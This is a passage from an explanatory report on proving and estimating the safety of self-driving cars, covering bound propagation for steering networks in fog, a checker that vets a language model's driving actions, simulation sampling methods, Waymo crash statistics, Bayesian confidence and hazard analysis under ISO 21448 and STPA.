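A car described as "end-to-end" may or may not have a checking layer. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that the term describes how engineers train a network. Corrections pass back through the whole network during training, but it may still have several parts with outputs that engineers can test.

### Bounding a network's output

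Bound propagation covers a whole range of inputs with one calculation, whereas testing a network on a thousand images proves nothing about untested images. In the networks considered here, each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

Suppose a network has two neurons. Its input s is the strength of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense), and its output y is how many degrees the fog shifts the steering.

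neuron 1 = max(0, s)

neuron 2 = max(0, 2s − 1)

y = neuron 1 − neuron 2

In clear air and in dense fog y is 0, so a team that tested only those two conditions would find no effect. At s = 0.5, however, y is 0.5. The calculation has to find limits on y that hold for every s:

1. The crudest way is to push the range through each neuron separately. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. This is correct but loose, because it allows neuron 1 to be 1 while neuron 2 is 0, and no single value of s produces that.
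2. CROWN, the best-known family of methods, keeps track of how each neuron depends on s. Neuron 1 is simply s. Neuron 2 bends at s = 0.5, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. Over this range it is never above s and never below 0.
3. Substituting those lines into y = s − neuron 2 puts y between s − s and s − 0, so it lies between 0 and 1. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution from the output back to the input, one layer at a time.
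4. Cutting the range in two tightens the result. Up to s = 0.5 neuron 2 is off and y = s. Above that, y = 1 − s. In both halves y lies between 0 and 0.5, which is exact.

If the car can tolerate a shift of 0.8 degrees, the first three steps fail to prove the network safe and the fourth succeeds. The cut in this example happens to fall exactly at the bend. Cutting into three equal pieces instead would give a limit of 0.67 degrees, which is still within the tolerance.

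The calculated range always contains the true one but can be wider, so if it lies within the tolerance, the tolerance is met at every fog strength considered. A calculated range that extends beyond the tolerance may reflect a real failure or only a loose calculation.

### Proving steering between test cases

In September 2026, three researchers at Western Michigan University applied CROWN to networks that steer a simulated car. Their paper, *Testing Between the Test Cases*, covers a highway and an urban arterial road, but not the arterial's junctions. The car has one front camera and drives at a constant 20 mph, and the network controls only the steering. For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear images and another on clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images.

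They first had to describe fog as a set of inputs. Letting every pixel vary independently would include images that no camera could record. Instead, they rendered a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position in the simulator and blended them:

image(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image)

The calculation then has one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers had also tried a physical formula for fog, which produced images that looked reasonably like the simulator's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element. The proof covers the blends exactly but real weather only approximately, because a half-and-half blend may not look like thinner fog.

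The networks are small. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The highway networks receive images of 84 by 28 pixels, while a Tesla's eight 5-megapixel cameras together provide about 17,000 times as many pixels.

A limit on steering in one image does not yet keep a car in its lane, because a car leaves its lane through errors that persist. For a steady steering error Δδ (in radians) that lasts for T seconds, the researchers calculate the sideways drift as:

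drift = v²T²Δδ ÷ 2L

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles, about 3 metres. The simulated car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side, so with T at 1.85 seconds it can tolerate an error of 0.84 degrees. The researchers fitted T to the highway laps and reused it on the arterial. At 40 mph with the same T, the tolerance would fall to 0.21 degrees.

The test then compares this tolerance with the average shift over the whole road. The fog strength can vary by position, and the software divides the range of fog strengths at each position into 16 pieces. The table shows the results alongside the laps the researchers drove in the simulator.

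| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all four conditions | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Arterial, all four conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

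No network left its lane in a condition for which it had a proof, though the margin was sometimes small. In low sun on the arterial, the proved network drifted as far as 0.67 metres, the most it could without leaving its lane. The proof covers only the shift from the network's own steering in clear weather, so it does not account for mistakes the network already makes in clear weather.

For the two networks that stayed in their lane but had no proof, the software found patterns of fog and darkness, stronger at some positions than at others, that push the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance. A loose calculation therefore does not explain the missing proofs. The simulator cannot vary fog along a road, but real fog often comes in patches.

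In the arterial network trained only on clear images, full-strength fog shifted the steering by an average of 0.69 of the tolerance and full-strength low sun by 0.37, so the network would have passed a check at full strength alone. At intermediate strengths, the shift reached 1.01 in fog and 1.87 in low sun. The researchers interpret this as a failure between the test cases, since the network left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

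But those laps used full-strength fog and low sun, so a larger shift at some other strength cannot have pushed the car out of its lane. Averaging the shift over the whole road may be a better explanation. The 133 positions on the arterial span more than three minutes of driving, and an error can take the car out of its lane in only 1.85 seconds. A shift of twice the tolerance along a tenth of the road adds only 0.2 times the tolerance to the average. A limit on the average over every 2-second stretch would be closer to what lane-keeping requires. The researchers plan to test the intermediate strengths on the road in later work.

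Each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one test case in the simulator. That is quick enough to repeat after every retraining, at least for networks of this size.

### Checking what the network proposes

Engineers can also check each of the network's outputs before the car acts on it, without proving anything about the network itself. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, found that existing proof methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception, and recommended using monitors and safe fallbacks on the road. The online verification described earlier checks outputs in this way and works with any planner, because it needs only the proposed path.

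*SanDRA*, by researchers at TUM, applies it to a language model that makes the tactical decisions. Software describes the scene to the model in text, including the positions, speeds and lanes of nearby vehicles. The model chooses from 12 actions, which combine four choices of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with three choices of lane (stay, left or right), and ranks its best three.

The software translates each action into temporal logic. For example, "stop" becomes a formula requiring the car to eventually come to a standstill and remain there. The software then computes the car's reachable set for that action, which is the set of states the car can reach while satisfying the formula, excluding any that overlap the space other road users may occupy. If the set is empty at any moment before the end of the planning period, the software rejects the action. The car takes the first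 action that passes, or a fail-safe path if none does.

In one example, a car was approaching traffic lights behind another vehicle, and the user had asked it to "drive faster". The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, which the software rejected because it found no safe state after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second choice, which was to change lane at the same speed. The option of slowing down in lane passed the collision check. When the researchers added German traffic rules, that option failed too, because the car was too close to the vehicle ahead to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, and the car used its fail-safe path.

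The SanDRA paper compares its method with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, on simulated motorways. Each method drove 90 runs of about 6 seconds, using ten starting scenes in each of three traffic settings. Both used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The distances in the table are averages over the three settings and include only completed runs.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance | Time steps with a fail-safe action |
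|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 of 90 | 105 m | – |
| SanDRA, likeliest motion of others | 72 of 90 | 102 m | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 75 m | 25% |
| SanDRA, every allowed motion of others | 90 of 90 | 96 m | 6% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 76 m | 26% |

When the checking step predicted only the most likely motion of the other cars, there were still 18 collisions in 90 runs, so the step adds little if its predictions are too narrow. Allowing for every permitted motion removed the collisions and reduced the distance driven by about 6 metres. Applying the traffic rules reduced the distance much more, mainly because most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead.

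The 90 clean runs confirm that the software behaves as the proof guarantees. They are little evidence of how often real drivers would exceed the limits, because the simulated drivers stayed within them. The checker also received the other cars' positions from the simulator, so detection errors such as missing a motorcycle could not occur.

Speed is also an obstacle. In a separate test, GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, and a car at 14 m/s covers 78 metres in that time. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds, and the check took 0.03 seconds. Checking all 12 actions without a language model was faster than waiting for the model's answer. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the checker, and the language model only helps choose among the safe actions.

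### Two guarantees compared

The steering proof bounds how much a modelled disturbance, such as fog, can change a network's output. It requires the network's weights and has been applied to single-task networks of up to about 100,000 neurons. It cannot show that a car will turn left only if the gap is long enough, because that rule does not limit how far fog may shift a steering angle. To prove that rule, engineers would have to define the set of all camera images in which the gap is too short.

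A checker bounds the driving model's actions, whatever the size of its network. Deployed models have far more neurons than any proof has covered, so a checker is more practical for them than a proof. It still relies on the perception software's estimate of the scene.

Bound propagation could be more useful for that software than for the driving model. Engineers could prove that a small pedestrian-detection network that detects someone in a clear image still detects them at every strength of fog. This would support one of the checker's assumptions, but only for people the network detects in clear weather.

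The value of a checker also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the network. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network proposes a path into a collision in 1 in 100,000 left turns and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those. If the two fail independently, a collision path gets through in 1 in 10 million turns, which is within the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ calculated earlier. If half of the network's mistakes come from objects that both overlook, a collision path gets through in about 1 in 200,000 turns, 50 times as often.

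According to Waymo, the part of its model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. Trajectory generation and validation may therefore share some errors, but Waymo does not explain in its posts how much the checking layer relies on those signals. A check on raw lidar points, as in certified control, would share fewer errors with the trajectory generator.

### Gaps that remain

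Some failures fall outside both guarantees. A cyclist hidden in the glare of a low sun may appear in neither the blended images nor the checker's list of road users. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain why such gaps are hard to find in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese road sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it, even though a network that saw only a few examples in training may not have learned it. A monitor that checks the type of road and the weather would miss the problem with the rare sign, because the car is still inside its operational design domain.

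Neither method tests whether a safe decision is also sensible. In Elluswamy's puddle case, for example, both ways around the puddle may be safe, and the choice between them is a matter of preference.

Neither produces a probability. As with the worst-case driving rules, engineers would also need to know how often the assumptions fail. For the steering proof, that includes how often cars meet conditions outside the blended images. The simulated laps and runs cannot provide those rates because the researchers chose the conditions.

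## Estimating the remaining risk by simulation and road miles

Engineers can estimate the missing rates by treating the whole vehicle as a black box, putting it into simulated or real traffic, and recording how often it crashes. This method doesn't require them to interpret a network's weights or define a correct decision, which O'Kelly and colleagues thought infeasible, but it needs a very large number of trials that resemble the driving the car will do later.

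Matthew O'Kelly, who led the work on APEX at Pennsylvania, also led a 2018 proposal with researchers from Stanford and MIT to estimate the probability of an accident instead of proving that none could happen. They still saw a use for proofs, because a proof can hold even if the mix of traffic changes.

### Counting simulated crashes

Let X stand for everything that varies from one simulated run to the next, such as where the other cars start, how fast they travel and how their drivers behave. Engineers draw X from a base distribution P₀, which gives the assumed probability of each traffic situation. A function f then scores the safety of the run. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision that occurs during the run. They wanted the probability that this score falls to a threshold γ or below:

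p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

The simplest method, plain sampling, is to simulate N runs and count the dangerous ones. When p is small, the relative error of the result is about 1 ÷ √(Np), so a relative error of ε requires:

N ≈ 1 ÷ (pε²)

To estimate the risk with an error of 10%, engineers need enough simulated runs to see about 100 dangerous events. If the risk of a left turn is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the limit used earlier, that takes about 670 million turns, or 210 years of driving at ten seconds per turn.

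The 2018 simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, but drawing camera images for the car made it about 15 times slower. With images, the work would take a thousand processors about 39 days, and engineers would have to repeat it after each software change.

### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then corrects the risk estimate for their increased frequency. In a hypothetical example, a left turn can end in a collision only if the oncoming driver accelerates hard. If one driver in 100,000 does this, and one in 100 of those turns ends in a collision, the true risk is 10⁻⁷ per turn.

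Engineers simulate 100,000 turns and make the driver accelerate hard in half of them, which produces about 500 collisions. Each collision counts as 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ of a collision, because the driver accelerates hard in 10⁻⁵ of turns on the road but in half of the simulated turns. The estimated collision probability per turn is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 100,000 = 10⁻⁷, which is correct. Plain sampling would need 5 billion turns to produce 500 collisions.

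This works so well because the engineers already knew what causes the collisions. With real software they usually don't. The ideal method would sample only dangerous situations, in proportion to their probability under P₀, but calculating that distribution requires p, the number they are looking for. The cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds:

1. Draw a few thousand situations from the base distribution and simulate them.
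2. Pick out the most dangerous 1%, even if none of them is a crash.
3. Move the sampling distribution towards those situations, giving more weight to the ones that are likelier under P₀.
4. Draw new situations from the changed distribution and repeat. The worst 1% should become more dangerous in each round.
5. Draw a final sample from the best distribution found, and correct each result by the ratio of its two probabilities, as in the left-turn example.

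O'Kelly and colleagues tried this on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California with five other cars driven by neural networks trained on recordings of human traffic. The learned sampling distribution boxed the tested car in and made the cars behind it 20% faster.

The cross-entropy method found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but the gain in accuracy could be smaller. For the rarest event in one comparison, 100,000 plain runs gave a probability of 20 in a million with a standard error of 14 in a million. The same number of cross-entropy runs gave 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that standard error, which is still nearly half of the estimate.

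The choice of f also affected which events the search found. The researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than front or rear collisions, and the search produced many of them.

### Changing only the critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a much larger gain, evaluating an automated car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing would have allowed. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by rewarding good outcomes. Their network controlled the surrounding cars and learned when one of them should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

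Ordinary driving is a poor source of training data for estimating this risk, because little happens at most moments. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real car on motorway and urban test tracks, adding simulated traffic to what the car perceived.

Leaving the uneventful moments unchanged also limits the correction. Suppose a simulation alters the behaviour of five drivers at each of 100 moments, and each alteration makes the chosen behaviour 5% less likely than on the road. The correction for the run is (1 ÷ 0.95)⁵⁰⁰, or about 140 billion. A few runs with such large corrections could dominate the estimate. If the simulation changes only two or three moves in a run, the corrections stay manageable.

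The two speed-ups are not directly comparable, because each depends on the scenario and on how rare the dangerous event is. If a method always needs 100,000 runs, its speed-up over plain sampling becomes 100 times larger when the event becomes 100 times rarer, because plain sampling then needs 100 times as many runs.

### A precise estimate can still be wrong

Neither method corrects errors in the base distribution. Suppose that in the left-turn example one driver in 20,000 accelerates hard, and the model assumes one in 100,000. The true risk is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the simulation still returns 10⁻⁷ with a sampling error of about 4.5%. More runs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the estimate. As with CVaR, a motorcycle that the model leaves out adds nothing to the estimated risk.

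O'Kelly and colleagues learned P₀ from video of human traffic, which they point out does not show how people interact with automated cars. The simulator adds further errors, because a network may react differently to simulated images than to real ones, just as the steering network described earlier reacted differently to two kinds of artificial fog.

Engineers can at least examine the effect of an uncertain rate without running new simulations. In the left-turn example, the number of drivers who accelerate hard affects only the correction, so if that number is five times as high, the estimate is too. Engineers can therefore calculate a range of risks for a range of assumptions, as long as they know which assumptions are doubtful.

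A simulation can find faults even when P₀ is inaccurate. If the car hits a vehicle that cuts in at a realistic speed, engineers can fix the problem without knowing exactly how common such cut-ins are. P₀ matters mainly for deciding which fault to fix first and for estimating the risk.

Waymo researchers have used real crashes instead of a model of traffic. They reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The researchers didn't have to guess how often these situations occur, because all of them came from real crashes. But the sample contains only situations that human drivers got into, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that only an automated car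 would make, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it.

### How many miles are enough

Driving on public roads removes the need for a simulator, and the traffic is real. The disadvantage is that serious crashes are rare. If they happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is:

P(no crash in n miles) = e^(−λn)

If the crash rate were 3 ÷ n per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a crash would be e⁻³, or about 5%. After n miles without a crash, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n per mile.

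In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year.

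Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. But its cars had been involved in fatal crashes, so the calculation for a fleet without any does not apply. The company does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. For less extreme outcomes, the evidence is much stronger:

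| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's rate in the first row comes from only three crashes. At 95% confidence, three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a rate of up to 0.029 per million miles, which is still about a seventh of the benchmark. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. With so few confirmed cases, the rate could be noticeably higher if even a few of the unknown ones were serious.

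The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund, published its own analysis in July. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies must send to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers', and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

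The comparison is probably slightly biased against Waymo, because about half of human drivers' crashes never appear in police records, whereas the company has strong reasons to report all of its own. However, the IIHS study is only partly independent, since it relies on Waymo's crash reports and on the mileage Waymo chooses to publish.

Both studies also need a definition of a crash, which greatly affects the rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, counting any contact. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, gives the IIHS figure as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

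### Disputes about the comparison

Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injuries of any severity, because about 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this increase, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes critics who object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which any new car could have. This is the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe.

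Insurance claims suggest that the age of the cars explains only a small part of the difference. According to Waymo, a study it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for the average human-driven car, and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The newer cars still had ordinary drivers, so the comparison does not show how Waymo would do against sober and attentive ones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

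Autonomous vehicles can also be compared with professional drivers. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, produced with Hunter College, compares Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* reports its finding that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times as high as those drivers' rate.

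Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes one of the three crashes behind the claim that they are. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit another car in the queue, killing one of that car's occupants and pushing the car into the Waymo. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the ratio of 1.5 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. The data therefore don't show which group is safer.

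Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. The share is high mainly because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the cars brake in ways other drivers don't expect. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404.

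Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. In 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, so gentler braking could hardly have helped. Smoother driving might have prevented some of the others.

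Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates, since nobody inside them can get hurt. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. If half of all the miles in Waymo's record were driven empty and caused no injuries at all, even outside the car, the injury rate for the other half would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the benchmark. Airbags in a Waymo open whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

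The biggest gap in the evidence is that other operators can't be assessed this way. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

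### What a fleet average cannot bound

Waymo's total covers five areas, and the evidence differs a lot between them. The table gives the number of crashes with serious injuries or deaths, calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the highest rate compatible with that number at 95% confidence.

| Area | Million miles | Crashes | Highest compatible rate per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
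| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but 8.6 million miles without one are too few to show that the cars are safer than human drivers there. In a city where the cars have not yet driven, the calculation gives no limit on the rate of serious crashes. Engineers can argue that the new city resembles the old ones, but they need evidence other than the crash count to support this. For example, Waymo's record includes almost no driving in snow because its cities get so little of it.

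A new software version raises the same problem. Waymo pools the data from all its versions, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme. To show from a new version's miles alone that its serious crash rate is below 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles on that version without such a crash. At 200 million miles a year, that would take a little under a month, and the new version would be carrying passengers throughout. A gradual release limits the harm, but the evidence takes longer to collect. Waymo says it does not use the crash comparison to decide whether a release is safe enough.

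Rare situations are harder still, because the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. Suppose a car meets a particular kind of construction zone once every 10,000 miles. Then 271.3 million miles contain about 27,000 encounters, and if none led to a crash, the limit would be about 1 in 9,000 per encounter. In November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways.

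Estimating the risk of a single type of decision requires a count of how often the cars make it. If Waymo's cars make ten unprotected left turns an hour at an average of 25 mph, as in the earlier examples, they would have made about 109 million of these turns. If all 15 of the injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions happened during those turns, the rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per turn, and at 95% confidence it could be as high as 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

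The limit in the earlier budget was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and also covered collisions without injuries. Many of the 15 crashes probably did not involve a left turn, so the true injury rate may be far lower. If a company published how many turns its vehicles made and which crashes happened during them, others could make this calculation properly. Even then, the result would be an average over easy and difficult turns.

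### Adding earlier confidence to the miles

The 3 ÷ n rule uses only the miles driven, as if engineers knew nothing about the car beforehand. Bayesian inference combines those miles with prior confidence in the car, which might come from proofs, simulations or the way the company developed the software. But engineers can rarely justify an exact probability for every possible crash rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, describe it as a simplification that avoids errors that would overestimate safety. In one simple form, engineers state only their confidence θ that the crash rate is no higher than some low value a. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. After n miles without a crash, the confidence that the rate is no higher than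 the required limit b is at least:

θe^(−an) ÷ (θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

The least favourable case places all the good possibilities exactly at a and all the bad ones just above b, where miles without a crash do the least to separate them. Take b as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a as a tenth of that. The distance needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death |
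|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

In the table, the method needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's calculation when initial confidence is 50%, so it doesn't reduce the driving needed for engineers with little other evidence. When initial confidence is 90%, it needs about a quarter as many miles as their calculation, so much of the case for safety depends on the argument for θ instead of on road miles. If engineers claim 90% but the evidence supports only 50%, 76 million miles of driving justify a confidence of about 68%, not 95%.

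The same reasoning can guide how quickly a fleet grows. Popov and colleagues cite work by Bishop and others, who argue that companies inevitably start small and expand as long as nothing goes wrong, because an early claim of very high safety may be mistaken. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the car has no fault that could cause a death, and assume the worst about the other 10%. After n miles without such a death, the probability of one is below 3% over the next n miles and below 0.4% over the next n ÷ 10 miles. A company can therefore limit the risk of each expansion by adding few miles compared with the distance already driven, but only if the software and the roads stay much the same.

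### Building the rate from hazards and failures

Popov and colleagues, from City St George's, University of London, and Intel, try to predict the accident rate from its causes. In their model the car is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at a junction, whether it is travelling above 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars move between these states. The car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it, and the driving policy, which includes the planner and any safety monitor, may then respond badly.

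The researchers calculated the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours of driving, which is just over a year without a break:

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000; policy is perfect when it detects the hazard in time | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour of braking; perception is perfect | 1.2% | just over 2% |

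They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. If so, the decision controller deserves more attention than perception, but the conclusion depends on their assumptions about what happens after the car overlooks a hazard. In the study that combined both kinds of failure, the car always detected an overlooked hazard before an accident could happen, and the policy then failed at most 10⁻³ times per hour.

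Suppose instead that a car meets 100 hazards an hour, overlooks 1 in 10,000 of them, and crashes in 1 in 100 of those cases. It would then have 10⁻⁴ accidents an hour, about 30 times the rate from policy failures in the table. The researchers had no data for some of these values, so they varied them to see which ones affected the result.

The model also classes an accident as serious only if the car is travelling faster than 15 m/s, because it covers collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. It would class hitting a pedestrian at 14 m/s as a minor accident, so it would need more categories for city driving.

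A model like this is useful because engineers can replace individual parts of it. Before a fleet enters a new city, they could measure how often local drivers brake hard at junctions and recalculate the accident rate without waiting for accidents. After a software update, they could change only the planner's failure rate. Popov and colleagues say that once a fleet has driven enough to establish its accident rate directly, putting the same data through the model would give a less certain answer. They recommend the model for early estimates, for dividing permitted failures among components, and for predicting safety in places where the car has not yet driven.

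## Hazard analysis and the safety case

Popov and colleagues could predict accidents only from the causes they had put into their model. Proofs, checkers and simulations have the same limitation, because they can deal only with hazards that someone has thought of. Safety engineers therefore do more than calculate rates. They search for hazards, write a requirement for each one, gather evidence that the car meets the requirements, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

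### Harm without a fault

In the left turn, the car could turn into the path of a motorcycle even if every sensor and computer worked exactly as designed, because its perception network cannot pick out a motorcycle against a low sun. Harm from a function that works as designed but is not good enough falls under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality".

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a triggering condition as a scenario or input that reveals such a weakness. Here the weakness is the network's poor handling of glare, and the triggering condition is a low sun behind a motorcycle. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) sets out the standard's four areas, and the table gives examples of them from the left turn.

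| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an oncoming car in clear daylight | Area 2: a motorcycle in low sun, after tests have revealed the problem |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual vehicle that nobody tested but the car handles well | Area 3: a polished tanker that reflects an empty road, before anyone has met one |

Engineers try to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. When a test reveals a new problem, the problem moves from Area 3 to Area 2. A better sensor can then move it to Area 1. Alternatively, the company can exclude the situation, for example by not letting the car turn left towards a setting sun.

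Nobody can list what is in Area 3, so engineers have to argue that little of it remains. Burton and McDermid find that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for this. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how engineers can derive one. They choose a principle such as a positive risk balance, pick a benchmark such as accident statistics, calculate the permitted rate of a given harm, and convert that rate into pass/fail test targets. The standard therefore provides a way to derive a number, but the manufacturer has to choose it.

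Statistics can also show how often surprises still occur. The mathematician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

share of future events of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events recorded

Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 dangerous situations, and 40 of them are of a kind recorded only once. About 2% of future dangerous situations will be of a kind nobody has recorded. If the fleet meets a dangerous situation every 5,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 250,000 miles. This estimate does not measure how severe the new kinds will be, and it applies only while the fleet drives in similar traffic. It also depends on how engineers sort the situations. If they put every situation involving a motorcycle into one category, fewer kinds appear only once and Area 3 looks smaller.

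### Taking a lane change apart

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. Burton and McDermid note that ISO 21448 includes an example of STPA applied to a motorway driving system.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For a lane change, the loss is an injury and the hazard is getting too close to another vehicle.
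2. Draw the control structure. The decision controller orders the lane change, the trajectory planner and tracking control carry it out, and the perception software reports back. Above them, the company chooses the software and the operational design domain.
3. Take each command and ask how it could cause the hazard.
4. Look for the causes of each unsafe command, and write requirements that prevent them.

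Step 3 uses four standard questions. The table applies them to the command "move into the left lane" in the lane change from the section on proofs, where a car travelling at 20 m/s is to pass a lorry. The examples are illustrative.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The right lane closes ahead, and the car stays in it until it has to stop in moving traffic | Look for a gap early enough to finish before the closure |
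| The controller gives it | A car from a third lane is moving into the same gap | Check the lane beyond the target lane |
| The timing or order is wrong | The gap was long enough when the sensors measured it, but the car starts to move half a second later | Add the delay to the required gap |
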